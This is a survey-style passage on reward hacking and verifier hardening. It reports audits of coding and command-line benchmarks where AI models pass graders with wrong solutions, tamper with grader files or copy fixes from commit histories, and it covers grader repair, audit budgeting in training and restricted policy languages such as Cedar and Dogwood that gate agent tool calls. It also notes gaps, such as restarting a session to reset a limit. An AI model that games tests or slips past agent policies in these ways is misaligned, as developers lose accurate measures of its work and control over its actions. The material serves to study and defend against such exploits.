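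In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks. They told three models to look for shortcuts but did not show them the graders' code. A language model then read every passing run and classed 75% as hacks. The team checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no mistakes. If those 49 had been a random sample, up to about 6% of the rest could still be mislabelled.

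OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set that engineers had already screened once. These were the tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and engineers reviewed them separately.

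| Audit | What counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-bench Pro V2 | Wrong solution that passes | Extra tests and language models | 23 of 100 sampled tasks |
| Rajan, DeepSWE (coding) | The same | The same | 9 of 112 tasks |
| Rajan, Terminal-Bench 4.1 (command line) | The same | The same | 2 of 62 tasks |
| Zeng and colleagues, five benchmarks | Full reward without doing the task | A language model, with 49 environments checked by hand | 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) |
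| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 only | The same | The same | 47 of 89 tasks |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Flawed tests or description | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of 138 hard tasks |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Flawed tests or description | Agents and a researcher, or five engineers per task | 200 or 249 of 731 tasks |

OpenAI's high percentages mostly concern tests that reject correct work. In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required one particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task. The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong work, because it selected tasks that a model had failed. In SWE-bench Pro, the agents identified weak tests as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks (about 30), and the engineers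 did so in 9.4% (about 69).

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its tasks. Rajan audited the repaired version and still found hacks in 23 of 100 tasks. Another 35 had a passing solution whose correctness was unclear, so the true share could be much higher.

Results also depend on which model is the attacker. In an earlier test on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan found wrong patches for 22.4% of them with Claude Sonnet 4 and for 57.8% with Sonnet 5.5. That test used a broader definition of wrong, which included any passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. When only inputs described in the issue counted, the figure for Sonnet 5.5 was 21.8%.

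In these runs the attacker saw part of the reference fix, with instructions not to return it. When it did not see any of the fix, 31% of its passing patches were correct. A model may solve a task properly even when told to cheat, so an audit that counts every passing attack will overstate how often tests reward wrong work.

Such attacks show what a grader permits, which can differ from what models do when they try to solve the task. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The share was higher in data used to train an open coding agent, where a language model judged 6.9% of 873 passing solutions to be wrong. Other reviews produced estimates between 6.4% and 10.5%.

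### Kinds of exploit

Many of the hacks work only on the cases the grader tests. One submission to SWE-bench Pro V2 was supposed to add a security check but rejected only the inputs that appeared in the tests. Other hacks produce the evidence the grader checks for without doing the work. Zeng and colleagues describe a script that was meant to diagnose failing disks but based its report on the names of the test files. More drastic attacks tamper with the files or software the grader uses. Moving the grader to a separate machine can prevent tampering, but a solution tailored to the test cases will still pass.

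A model can also get the correct answer by a forbidden method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Tests of the final patch cannot detect this because the patch is correct, so the grader would need a record of how the model produced it.

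### Do weak tests spoil training?

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of ordinary false positives in a preregistered experiment, meaning the main analyses were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems, with five runs of each. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. After 400 training steps, Zhang tested both on new problems graded with the larger set.

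The version trained with the larger set did only 0.20 percentage points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. But the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a designer who watched only that reward would have overestimated the model's progress.

A false positive here was a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The main experiment produced 2,821 of them. An audit under written rules, with people deciding the difficult cases, confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, so failing the larger set is also an imperfect standard. The confirmed errors looked like ordinary mistakes, and the model already made them before training. Their share did not grow during training, so the model apparently had not learned to exploit the original tests.

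Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but training models of this size for 400 steps provides little evidence about larger models trained for longer. The arithmetic experiment also shows that a false positive can be far more damaging when a model can easily trigger it.

### Finding and repairing weak graders

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* tests fuzzing on deliberately faulty graders. These graders accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while stricter versions accepted none of the same outputs. Because the faults were planted, these rates don't measure how common such faults are, and the experiment is more useful for comparing fixes. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers the maths grader accepted from 83% to 23%, and adding a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to zero.

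The same work tested existing open-source checkers on 40 correct and 60 wrong maths answers. One accepted ten of the wrong answers, a stricter one accepted none, and neither rejected a correct answer. All ten of those wrong answers contained the right value but did not present it as a final answer in the required form, so another designer might have counted some of them as correct. A third checker accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero is little evidence that it can detect wrong calls.

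Fuzzing can show where a test suite is weak, but someone still has to write better tests. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known hacks, but 65 of 105 failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct work. Running each new test on the reference solution filters these out. Each test must also fail on the hack it is meant to block. A language model judged whether the tests did, but of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right. With both checks in place, a later version of the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set.

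Zhang found an easy way to decide which test suites to repair first. Before training, the model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the designer counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. This count correlated with the number of false positives rewarded in training at about 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

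Zeng and colleagues combined isolation with repeated repairs. They moved each grader to a separate environment and copied only the expected outputs into it. One AI agent then searched for exploits with the grader's code in view, while another repaired the grader. Each repair had to accept known correct solutions and allow a new attempt at solving the task to succeed. A weaker model did the repairs, and stronger models then attacked the result. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

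| Grader | Solving the task | Attack without help | Attack with known exploits | Attack with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone defeated most of the known exploits but barely helped against an attacker who could read the grader's code. Repairs helped against such attacks, but 63.1% still succeeded. Repairs can also cause false negatives. When the team accepted repairs without checking them, the task success rate fell to 71.2%.

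### Spending a limited number of careful checks

A better verifier may be too slow or expensive to run on every output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, use it on only some of the outputs that pass a cheaper grader. Their training method, GRPO, generates a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If k of K attempts pass and the rest all get the same lower reward, the strength of the push towards each passing attempt is

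√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k))

In a group of 16 attempts, a passing attempt's normalized advantage is 3.75 if only one passes, about 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. An undetected hack therefore has the most influence when few other attempts pass, so Li and colleagues audit those groups first.

The size of the penalty for a hack also matters. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a group contains four hacks and twelve ordinary failures, and the audit reduces the hacks' reward to 0.5, all sixteen attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead reduced it to −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, so training pushes the model away from the hacks as strongly as it would have pushed towards them without the audit.

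The experiment started with a model that already cheated in about 24% of its attempts at programming problems, and the budget allowed audits of a third of the attempts that passed. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced cheating to almost zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing groups in random order used about twice as many checks, and the model still cheated in 36% to 52% of attempts near the end of training. The method depends on a reliable stronger verifier. In this experiment the verifier was a full test suite, a kind of grader that other audits have found to accept wrong work.

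All these remedies search for errors, and none proves that no errors remain. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to attack graders for scientific problems, and it succeeded on none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs in known ways and found that 5 of 40 graders accepted results they should have rejected. One gave full marks even when NaN replaced the locations it was supposed to check. The agent had attacked four of these five graders without finding the fault.

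### What would a restricted grader prevent?

A designer could rule out some of these errors by restricting the grader. Suppose the grader parses the whole output, rejects anything that does not fit a fixed format, compares each field with a reference, and never runs submitted code. These restrictions prevent it from scoring a number in the working as the final answer, and prevent a submission from interfering with it by running code. If the output length is also limited, the grader can be simple enough for a solver to prove that it accepts only matching fields.

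The proof would not show that the reference is correct or that the fields capture what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker compared only the models' labels for individual cases. One model listed labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of hard tasks, and a stricter parser would have accepted the same answers.

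Checkers that require a strict format also reject correct answers written in another form. These errors may become less common during training, because a model can learn the format. In one case from the survey, models learned to put their answers in the box that a maths checker required.

For some tasks, a restricted grader can check only part of the output. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark where agents use simulated phone apps to send messages or change calendars. Its grader requires exact matches on fixed fields such as identifiers, uses a language model to judge free text, and checks the order and timing of actions. On 450 runs labelled by hand, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. It accepted 95% of the correct runs, compared with 83% for the language model. The comparison does not isolate the effect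 of exact matching, because the combined grader also made several other checks.

A restricted grader could check an essay's length or references but not its argument, because no short list of fields determines an essay's quality. The usual way to judge a program's behaviour, unless it comes with a machine-checked proof, is to run it. The designer can run it in an isolated environment and pass only the results, in a fixed format, to a restricted grader. The grader can compare every result correctly and still accept a wrong program if the program happens to give the right answer on the inputs the designer chose.

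## Why do some web and security engineers advise using the least powerful language?

A grader that accepts only a fixed format and never runs submitted code follows older advice from web design. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, argued in *Principles of Design* (1998) that designers should pick the least powerful language that can do the job. In 2006 an architecture group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web, approved a fuller version, *The Rule of Least Power* by Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn. It covers information, constraints and programs published on the Web.

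These engineers advise it mainly because other people can do more with something written in a less powerful language. Suppose a site publishes weather data in RDF, a format that states facts as simple records. A visitor can put the records in a table, average them, plot them or combine them with other data. If the site instead displays the weather with a Java applet, a small program embedded in the page, a search engine may not detect that the page is about weather. Usually the only way to find out what the applet does is to run it. Berners-Lee kept HTML from being a programming language so that other programs could index a page or extract a table of contents.

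The W3C documents do not discuss rewards, but their reasoning seems to apply to reward functions too. Knox and colleagues could audit most of the driving rewards with simple arithmetic, but they had to make extra assumptions for the one that runs a motion planner.

### What counts as power?

The rule ranks languages from plain data, through regular expressions and database queries, to general-purpose languages such as Java and C. Critics on the W3C's public mailing list objected that the rule never defines power. Henry Thompson, whose message Halpin (2006) quotes, gave the example of DTDs, which specify what an XML document may contain. DTDs are far from Turing-complete, yet deciding whether any document can satisfy a given DTD is NP-hard. Thompson wanted the editors either to advise only against unnecessary Turing-completeness or to explain how to measure power.

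Languages of equal power can also differ in how easy they are to analyse. Haskell and C are both Turing-complete, but Klyne (2005), in *W3C discussion*, had the impression that expressions in a pure functional language such as Haskell are easier to analyse than C programs, though he could not say exactly what that meant. One likely reason is that a pure function's result depends only on its arguments, so a reader can analyse it in isolation. A function in C or Python may depend on a variable that other code has changed, like the counter in the walking robot's reward.

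Hayes (2006), in *Re: Rule of Least Power*, argued that the rule confuses whether outsiders can get at information with what a language can compute. The two seem to have little to do with each other, and some languages that express very little are Turing-complete. Hayes also quoted Roger Cutler of Chevron, who had tried to follow the rule and given up. His users found simple declarative languages hard to learn, and tasks tended to grow until they needed obscure workarounds or a rewrite in a full programming language.

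Mendelsohn (2006) replied that the rule is meant to make people weigh the risk that a powerful language will make their information harder to reuse, not to define power rigorously or condemn powerful languages. De hÓra (2005) had already objected that designers of weak languages very often have to add power later, and the editors had responded by adding a warning that a language can be too weak. Mendelsohn (2012) later stressed that the rule concerns publishing on the Web and is not a general law of design.

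This reply defends the rule's wording but doesn't help an engineer decide which of two languages is weaker. Starting from the questions people will need to answer is more practical. The essay *We need less powerful languages* gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django uses regular expressions to match an address such as `/kittens/23/` to the function that displays kitten 23. To generate links, it also has to work backwards from the function and the number to the address. It can usually do this because the patterns are simple. If arbitrary Python code did the matching, no general method could find an input that leads to a given output.

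Regular expressions are still too powerful for this purpose, because a pattern with a wildcard may match many addresses and Django needs just one. Some patterns also take so long to process malicious inputs that attackers have used them to overload websites. A reward designer who wants to know which trajectories earn a high reward also works backwards from an output, so a language that makes this easy may be worth having even if it leaves other questions hard to answer.

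The essay's other example is a file that lists what to include in a Python package. Python carries out its lines in order, so an "exclude" line at the top has no effect on the "include" lines below it. At least two published projects make the mistake of putting "exclude" first. None of the 250 such files examined for the essay needed the ordering. Even in a language far from Turing-complete, a little extra power made the files harder to read and brought almost no benefit. A weighted sum of reward terms avoids this problem, since the order of the terms doesn't matter.

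### Input as a language

Berners-Lee later added to his note that least power matters for the security of any interface exposed to attack, a point he credited to Meredith Patterson, a co-founder of *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues treat a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings. The code that receives the input is then a *recogniser*, which should accept every string in the set and reject all others.

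The difficulty of this job depends on the language:

| Valid inputs | What a recogniser needs | Can a tool always tell whether two descriptions define the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, such as fixed-length records | Finitely many states | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free, such as nested brackets | States and a stack | Yes |
| General context-free, which may be ambiguous | The ability to follow several readings | No |
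| Context-sensitive | Memory proportional to the input | No |
| Anything a program can recognise | A general-purpose computer | No |

In the last row, a recogniser may also run forever on an invalid input. For example, if the valid inputs are the programs that eventually stop, recognising them means solving the halting problem.

Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to stay within the first two rows. Beyond these, no tool can always check a recogniser against its specification or confirm that two recognisers agree. Their technical report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), puts most network protocols outside those rows, because a length field near the start of a message determines how much data follows. Strictly, this holds only if the length has no upper limit. A one-byte field allows 256 lengths, and a finite automaton can have a separate branch for each. With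 a four-byte field the automaton would need billions of branches, so the class of a language is only a rough guide to how hard the language is to check.

If a recogniser accepts a bad input, the code that processes the input runs on data its author never expected. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and copies a 200-byte name into them. The extra bytes overwrite nearby memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can make the program carry out the attacker's instructions. The vulnerable program then contains an accidental computer, which Sassaman and colleagues call a *weird machine*, and the malicious input is the code that runs on it.

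To prevent this, LangSec advises programmers to write down the grammar of valid inputs, build a recogniser from it, and process nothing until the recogniser has accepted the whole input. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues use the term *shotgun parsing* for the opposite habit of scattering checks through the code that processes the input. If such a program finds an error halfway through an input, it has already acted on the first half.

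Even two recognisers that both work on ordinary inputs can disagree about unusual ones. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certificate authority signs after checking who owns the name on it. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attacker who owns badguy.com and requests a certificate for

`www.paypal.com\x00.badguy.com`

where `\x00` stands for a byte with the value zero. The authority's software reads the whole name, sees that it belongs to badguy.com and signs. A vulnerable browser treats the zero byte as the end of the text, so it reads the name as www.paypal.com and trusts the attacker's site as PayPal's. In a related case, one certificate listed several names. The OpenSSL library read only the first, Internet Explorer accepted two banks' names further down the list, and Firefox accepted any name at all because the list ended with a wildcard.

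### Does the advice work?

Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that LangSec's advice would have prevented 35 of them (74.5%). They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to accepting or trying to process invalid input. Most of the 12 flaws they thought the advice would not have prevented concerned cryptography or the timing of parallel operations.

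The reviewers did not attribute any of the 47 flaws to an input language that was too complex. Their review is therefore much stronger evidence for fully validating input before processing it than for using weaker languages. They also judged only one library, in hindsight, and two of the four, Bratus and Patterson, helped found LangSec. A stronger test would compare programs built with and without the method.

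A simple hand-written recogniser can also be hard to check. Momot and colleagues describe the Nginx web server's code for reading requests, which had the structure of a finite automaton. It contained 57 branching statements with 272 cases for single characters, and auditors could not follow it. One of its bugs went unnoticed until 2012, although experts had understood a very similar bug in another server since 2002.

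Poll (2018), in *LangSec revisited*, points out that many attacks need no parsing error. Suppose a website builds a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types as a name. If the visitor types a fragment of database code, the database parses the combined command correctly and carries it out. The website's fault is giving visitors access to powerful functions. According to Poll, most LangSec work has concentrated on parser bugs and neglected such attacks, although the same principle suggests a remedy. The website can fix the command's structure in advance and let visitors fill in only the values. Sassaman and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy, in which each application uses a small, safe subset of the database language. They also acknowledge that a correct parser alone cannot make a system unexploitable.

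### The reward as a recogniser

None of this work discusses reward functions, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. Sassaman and colleagues come closest in their 2011 technical report, which discusses security policies that an automaton enforces by reading the sequence of events in a running system. A trajectory is also a sequence of events. If a reward program returns 1 or 0 for each finished run, it is a recogniser, and the runs it accepts form a language. With a numerical reward, the runs whose return exceeds some threshold also form a language. The training algorithm takes the attacker's place because it searches for inputs that the recogniser accepts, including those it should reject.

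Several pieces of LangSec advice apply well to graders. Sassaman and colleagues describe computing power as a privilege that designers should grant sparingly, and a grader that runs submitted programs grants a great deal of it. A maths grader can also have a problem much like that of the certificate with several names. If it accepts an output when any of the marked answers is correct, a model can mark a hundred different answers. This trick fails if the format allows exactly one marked answer and the grader rejects everything else before comparing values.

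A designer who repairs a grader may want proof that the new version accepts nothing the old one rejected. A tool can always check this if both versions are finite automata. Sassaman and colleagues note that the question is undecidable for deterministic context-free languages, even though equality is decidable. A designer who expects to tighten a grader repeatedly therefore has a reason to keep its format simpler than LangSec's usual limit.

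A reward program can easily validate its whole input first when the reward comes at the end, as it does for most language-model graders. A robot's reward program usually has to return a number at every step, so it can check only the data it has received so far. If a sensor fails gradually, the program may return hundreds of rewards before the fault becomes obvious. The training system could hold back the rewards from each run until the complete run has passed a check.

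An optimiser also searches differently from a human attacker. Someone who reads the source code can construct an input containing the exact 20 bytes that trigger a flaw. A learner that only tries random variations has about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences to search and gets no reward for coming close. Such a learner is more likely to find flaws that increase its reward gradually, such as a slightly wrong weight, which a security audit of the parser would not look for. A language model that can read its grader's code can find both kinds.

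The analogy between parsers and reward programs fails most seriously on correctness. A parser is correct if it accepts exactly the inputs that its specification, such as a published file format, allows. A reward program often has no separate specification to check against, because the program is itself the only precise description of a good trajectory. For example, the distance reward with the circling loophole reads two distances, its inputs are easy to validate, and two programmers could easily write versions that agree, but both versions would contain the loophole.

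This resembles Poll's database attack, since in both cases the software does what its author wrote and someone else benefits. The web developer can prevent the attack by restricting what visitors may send, but restricting the distance reward's input would not help, because every lap consists of valid data.

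## What have deliberately restricted policy languages gained, and what did they give up?

Access control is one area where many engineers use a weaker language. Every online service needs rules about who may do what, such as who may edit a shared document. Programmers often write these rules as nested `if` statements in the service's own code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues point out in *Cedar* (2024) that a programmer can then easily drop a `not` by mistake. An auditor also has to read the application to find the rules. The paper describes an alternative called Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Cedar expresses only access rules, and its designers left out features so that a solver could answer questions about any set of policies.

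### One policy and how Cedar applies it

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, uses the example of an online learning platform. This policy lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

```
permit (
    principal,                      // whoever makes the request
    action == Action::"take",
    resource in Category::"CS"      // or in one of its subcategories
) when { resource.level == "100" };
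```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. Suppose the platform also forbids users without a premium subscription from taking premium courses. If someone adds an introductory course to the premium category, users without the subscription lose access to it, even if another policy permits it. The order of the policies doesn't matter, unlike the order of the lines in a Python packaging file.

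Cedar has no loops or recursion, and its policies can't change data. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, the number of evaluation steps is usually proportional to the input size, and at worst to its square.

Authors can also check their policies against a *schema*, which lists the application's types of users and resources, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. The checker rejects a policy that reads the level of something that has no level. A policy must also test whether an optional attribute is present before reading it.

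Some errors can still occur when Cedar evaluates a policy, such as an addition whose result is too large for a 64-bit integer. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is safe for a permit policy but can be dangerous for a forbid policy. Suppose a policy forbids payments when the amount plus the fee exceeds 1,000. If the amount is the largest number Cedar can store, adding the fee causes an overflow, Cedar ignores the policy, and a permit policy may let the payment through. A solver can find this fault because Cedar's translation into formulas uses 64-bit integers and tracks errors.

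### From a policy to a counterexample

One useful check is whether a policy denies every request, since an author rarely intends that. Torlak goes through this "denies all" analysis for the course policy. The analysis turns the question around and asks the solver for a request that the policy allows. Let c be an unknown course, and let anc(x) be the set of categories that contain x, directly or through other categories. In simplified form, the solver receives three conditions:

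- CS ∉ anc(CS)
- if CS ∈ anc(c), then anc(CS) ⊆ anc(c)
- CS ∈ anc(c) and level(c) = "100"

The last condition is the policy. The others prevent the CS category from containing itself and ensure that a course in CS also belongs to every category above CS.

The solver finds a solution in which c is a course called "Lean 101", with level 100, in the categories CS and All. But the solution also places All inside itself, which no real application would allow. The formula doesn't rule this out because the policy never mentions All. The analysis repairs the solution by removing the ancestors of every entity that the policy doesn't refer to, and keeps only the finitely many entities it needs. The policy's author can then inspect a concrete request in which Alice asks to take Lean 101 and the policy allows it.

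If the author had also required the level to be "200", no course could meet both conditions. The solver would find the formula unsatisfiable, which would prove that the policy denies everything.

Cutler and colleagues ban cycles by stating a separate condition for each entity that the policy can access. A single formula banning cycles among all categories would look simpler, but it needs a "for every" over an unlimited number of categories, which takes it outside the decidable class and can make the solver time out. Without any such condition, the solver would raise false alarms. For example, it could find a case where team A is in team B and team B is in team A, which is impossible in a real hierarchy.

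Torlak proves in Lean that the analysis is sound and complete, assuming that the solver is correct and that every entity the policies and data refer to exists.

### Speed and the cost of proofs

Cutler and colleagues measured how long it takes to check that a rewritten set of policies allows the same requests as the original, using three example applications modelled on GitHub, Google Drive and a to-do list. In one rewrite, a policy that covers a list of actions becomes a separate policy for each action. The two versions are equivalent until someone adds a new action to the schema as a member of one of the listed actions, because only the version with the list covers it. Encoding and solving took about 45 to 134 milliseconds, including the cases where the rewrite was wrong.

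Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, compared how fast it decides requests with two other policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego, on the same applications. Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. However, OpenFGA's developers had told them that the in-memory storage used in the test was mainly for debugging and not optimised. They compare policy analysis only qualitatively, saying that no earlier authorisation language has a translation to solver formulas that is sound, complete and decidable.

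By 2026, Torlak had verified five analyses from an AWS service. They determine whether a set of policies:

- denies everything
- allows everything
- allows everything that another set allows
- allows exactly the same requests as another set
- has no allowed request in common with another set

Writing and proving all five took one working day, though the framework they rely on had taken 663 hours of work. In a test on eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The largest example, with 15 policies, needed 448 queries and took seven seconds. The tool found possible authoring mistakes in three applications, such as a policy that another policy made redundant.

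Each new language feature needs new proofs. According to Torlak's abstract, three extensions took four to eight days each, but in the detailed figures, dates and times took eight days, key-value tags took four, and a new kind of entity type took only a few minutes because existing proofs covered most of it.

The proofs caught subtle bugs in the translation from policies to formulas. A decidable language makes a correct analyser possible, but the implementation can still contain errors.

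### Zelkova and a billion checks a day

Before AWS designed Cedar, it was already analysing access policies written in an older language, IAM (Identity and Access Management), which its customers use to control access to their data. A tool called Zelkova translates IAM policies into solver formulas and compares them. Policy 1 is strictly less permissive than policy 2 if policy 2 allows every request that policy 1 allows and some that policy 1 denies. To find out whether stored data is open to the public, Zelkova compares the customer's policy with one that allows anonymous access.

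According to Torlak, AWS runs Zelkova a billion times a day. This is strong evidence that solvers can routinely check policies written in restricted languages, even one like IAM that wasn't designed around a complete analysis. IAM is simpler than Cedar in some ways, since it has no nested expressions or user-defined types. However, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

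Checking a policy can also be slow in the worst case. *Block Public Access* (2020) reports that the underlying check is PSPACE-complete, which makes it too slow to run on millions of requests per second. AWS therefore extracts the part of a policy that concerns untrusted users, and can usually verify that part from its text alone, without a solver. If a solver is needed and runs out of time, the safe response is to treat the data as public and block outside access, which can lock out legitimate users.

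AWS also had customers who would not write specifications, so it built a service on top of Zelkova that lists who outside an account has access. The customer only has to decide whether each finding is acceptable. The designers of the driving rewards had apparently not written specifications either. A similar tool for rewards could list the outcomes that score higher than doing nothing, and the designer would only have to pick out the wrong ones.

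### Starlark, CEL and Dhall

Other restricted languages had different aims, and their designers left out different things:

| Language | Main use | What it leaves out | What its users gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlark, a dialect of Python | Instructions for building software | `while` loops, recursion, access to clocks and networks | The same inputs give the same result, so tools can reuse results and run files in parallel |
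| CEL (Common Expression Language) | Short conditions inside larger systems | Statements, recursion, and loops except over existing lists | The larger system can estimate a condition's worst-case cost and reject it in advance |
| Dhall | Configuration files | Recursion, and side effects other than imports | Authors can reduce a file to a standard form and confirm that a rewrite left the configuration unchanged |

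Programs in all three always stop, unless the surrounding system adds features that break the guarantee, but many questions about them are still undecidable. A Starlark `for` loop may run t times, so Starlark can express the step-counting reward, and no tool can decide for every Starlark function whether it ever returns 1. Dhall can multiply whole numbers of any size, so it can express equations like the one about three cubes. A short Dhall program can also take longer to stop than anyone would wait.

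Rego is based on Datalog, a database language whose programs always stop, but Cutler and colleagues note that equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Besides guaranteeing termination, Cedar's designers therefore had to choose every operator so that it translates into a decidable class of formulas. For example, Cutler and colleagues describe a version of Cedar that can multiply an integer variable by a constant but not by another variable.

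### Where the missing logic goes

Cedar's users give up a lot of convenience. They can match text against simple wildcard patterns and test whether something belongs to a set or a group, but they can't search a set for an item that meets a given condition. A social network could not write "you may see this post if one of your friends over 18 shared it" as a search through your friends. The application would have to work out the answer first and pass it to Cedar as an attribute. When Cutler and colleagues translated OpenFGA's GitHub example, they simplified it by giving each repository a single owner, where the original allowed several.

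Cedar's proofs don't cover anything the application calculates beforehand. If the application puts a user in the wrong group, Cedar correctly applies the policy to the wrong group. Reward machines have the same weakness in their labelling functions.

AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes *interceptors*, custom programs that run before or after each tool call an agent makes on AgentCore, AWS's platform for AI agents. Interceptors can carry out checks that Cedar can't express, but Cedar's analyses don't cover them.

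### Limiting what AI agents may do

AgentCore has used Cedar policies in a generally available product since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). When a language model proposes a tool call, such as issuing a refund, a gateway outside the model checks the call against the policies before allowing it. If a policy engine is attached, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. AWS argues that this approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

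Cedar evaluates each request separately. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, explains that this makes policies easier to audit, but that many of the limits companies want for agents apply to sequences of actions. For example, an agent might need approval before it acts, or might have to stop contacting outsiders once it has read confidential data.

AWS therefore built an extended language called Dogwood, which accepts every Cedar policy and adds conditions on what happened earlier in the same session. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists operators that test whether an event occurred within a given period, count events, or add up amounts. It also lists limits, including a maximum period of 24 hours and a maximum of three such operators per policy. The proofs in *SymCert* cover Cedar but not these additions.

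AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how a language model translates a bank's written rules into Dogwood. One rule blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The rule doesn't specify whether failed attempts count, and the translation counts them. If the agent tries to send $60,000, the gateway denies the transfer, then denies every later one in that session for the next 12 hours because the failed attempt has already put the total above the limit. AWS considers counting failed attempts the safer reading, but the bank may not have meant it. AWS recommends that people review the translations, because a compiler can confirm only that a policy is well formed.

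Dogwood can't express rules that depend on weekends or bank holidays, or rules that add up transfers across several sessions. A caller can therefore restart the count by supplying a new session identifier. Policies can deny a call but not edit it, so they can block a message that contains a social security number but can't remove the number.

Dogwood also has something close to an escape hatch, because a policy can call a separate AWS service to check free text. The service estimates how likely the text is to contain sensitive information, and the policy compares that score with a threshold. A solver could reason about the threshold, but it would need a model of the service to establish which texts get through.

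### How permissions differ from rewards

A Cedar policy produces one of two answers, while a reward program produces numbers, and training maximises their sum over a run, called the return. Dogwood's running total resembles a return, but Dogwood only compares it with a limit to decide whether to allow the next call.

The two also combine rules differently. One applicable forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. In a weighted sum, a large enough value for one term can outweigh almost anything else, as progress outweighed a crash in the CARLA driving reward.

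Unlike a proof about single rewards, a proof about single requests also extends to whole runs. If the policies deny every request to delete customer records, no sequence of permitted requests includes one, however the agent was trained. The faulty distance reward is bounded at every step, but its total can grow without limit. Permissions have a related limitation, because two requests that are harmless separately can do damage together, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an email.

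A policy that permits too much does harm only if someone makes a request it should have denied, whereas a reward that gives too many points for something trains the agent to do it. This difference is smaller for an agent that trains behind a gateway, since it can learn which calls succeed and use any gap in the policy that increases its reward.

A permission language can't replace a reward, because it doesn't rank the behaviours it allows. An agent under a policy that denies everything is perfectly safe but achieves nothing. AWS says, for example, that a rule that agents should act in the customer's best interest belongs in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

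A designer could still use both, writing fixed limits as forbid rules and leaving only the trade-offs to the reward. For example, a controller could reject any command above 40 newton-metres, so that the limit doesn't depend on the size of a penalty. This works for outcomes that the agent has to request, but a robot's fall or a car's crash usually results from many commands that were each acceptable, so there may be no single request to deny.

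## What happens when attackers optimise against incentives written in code?

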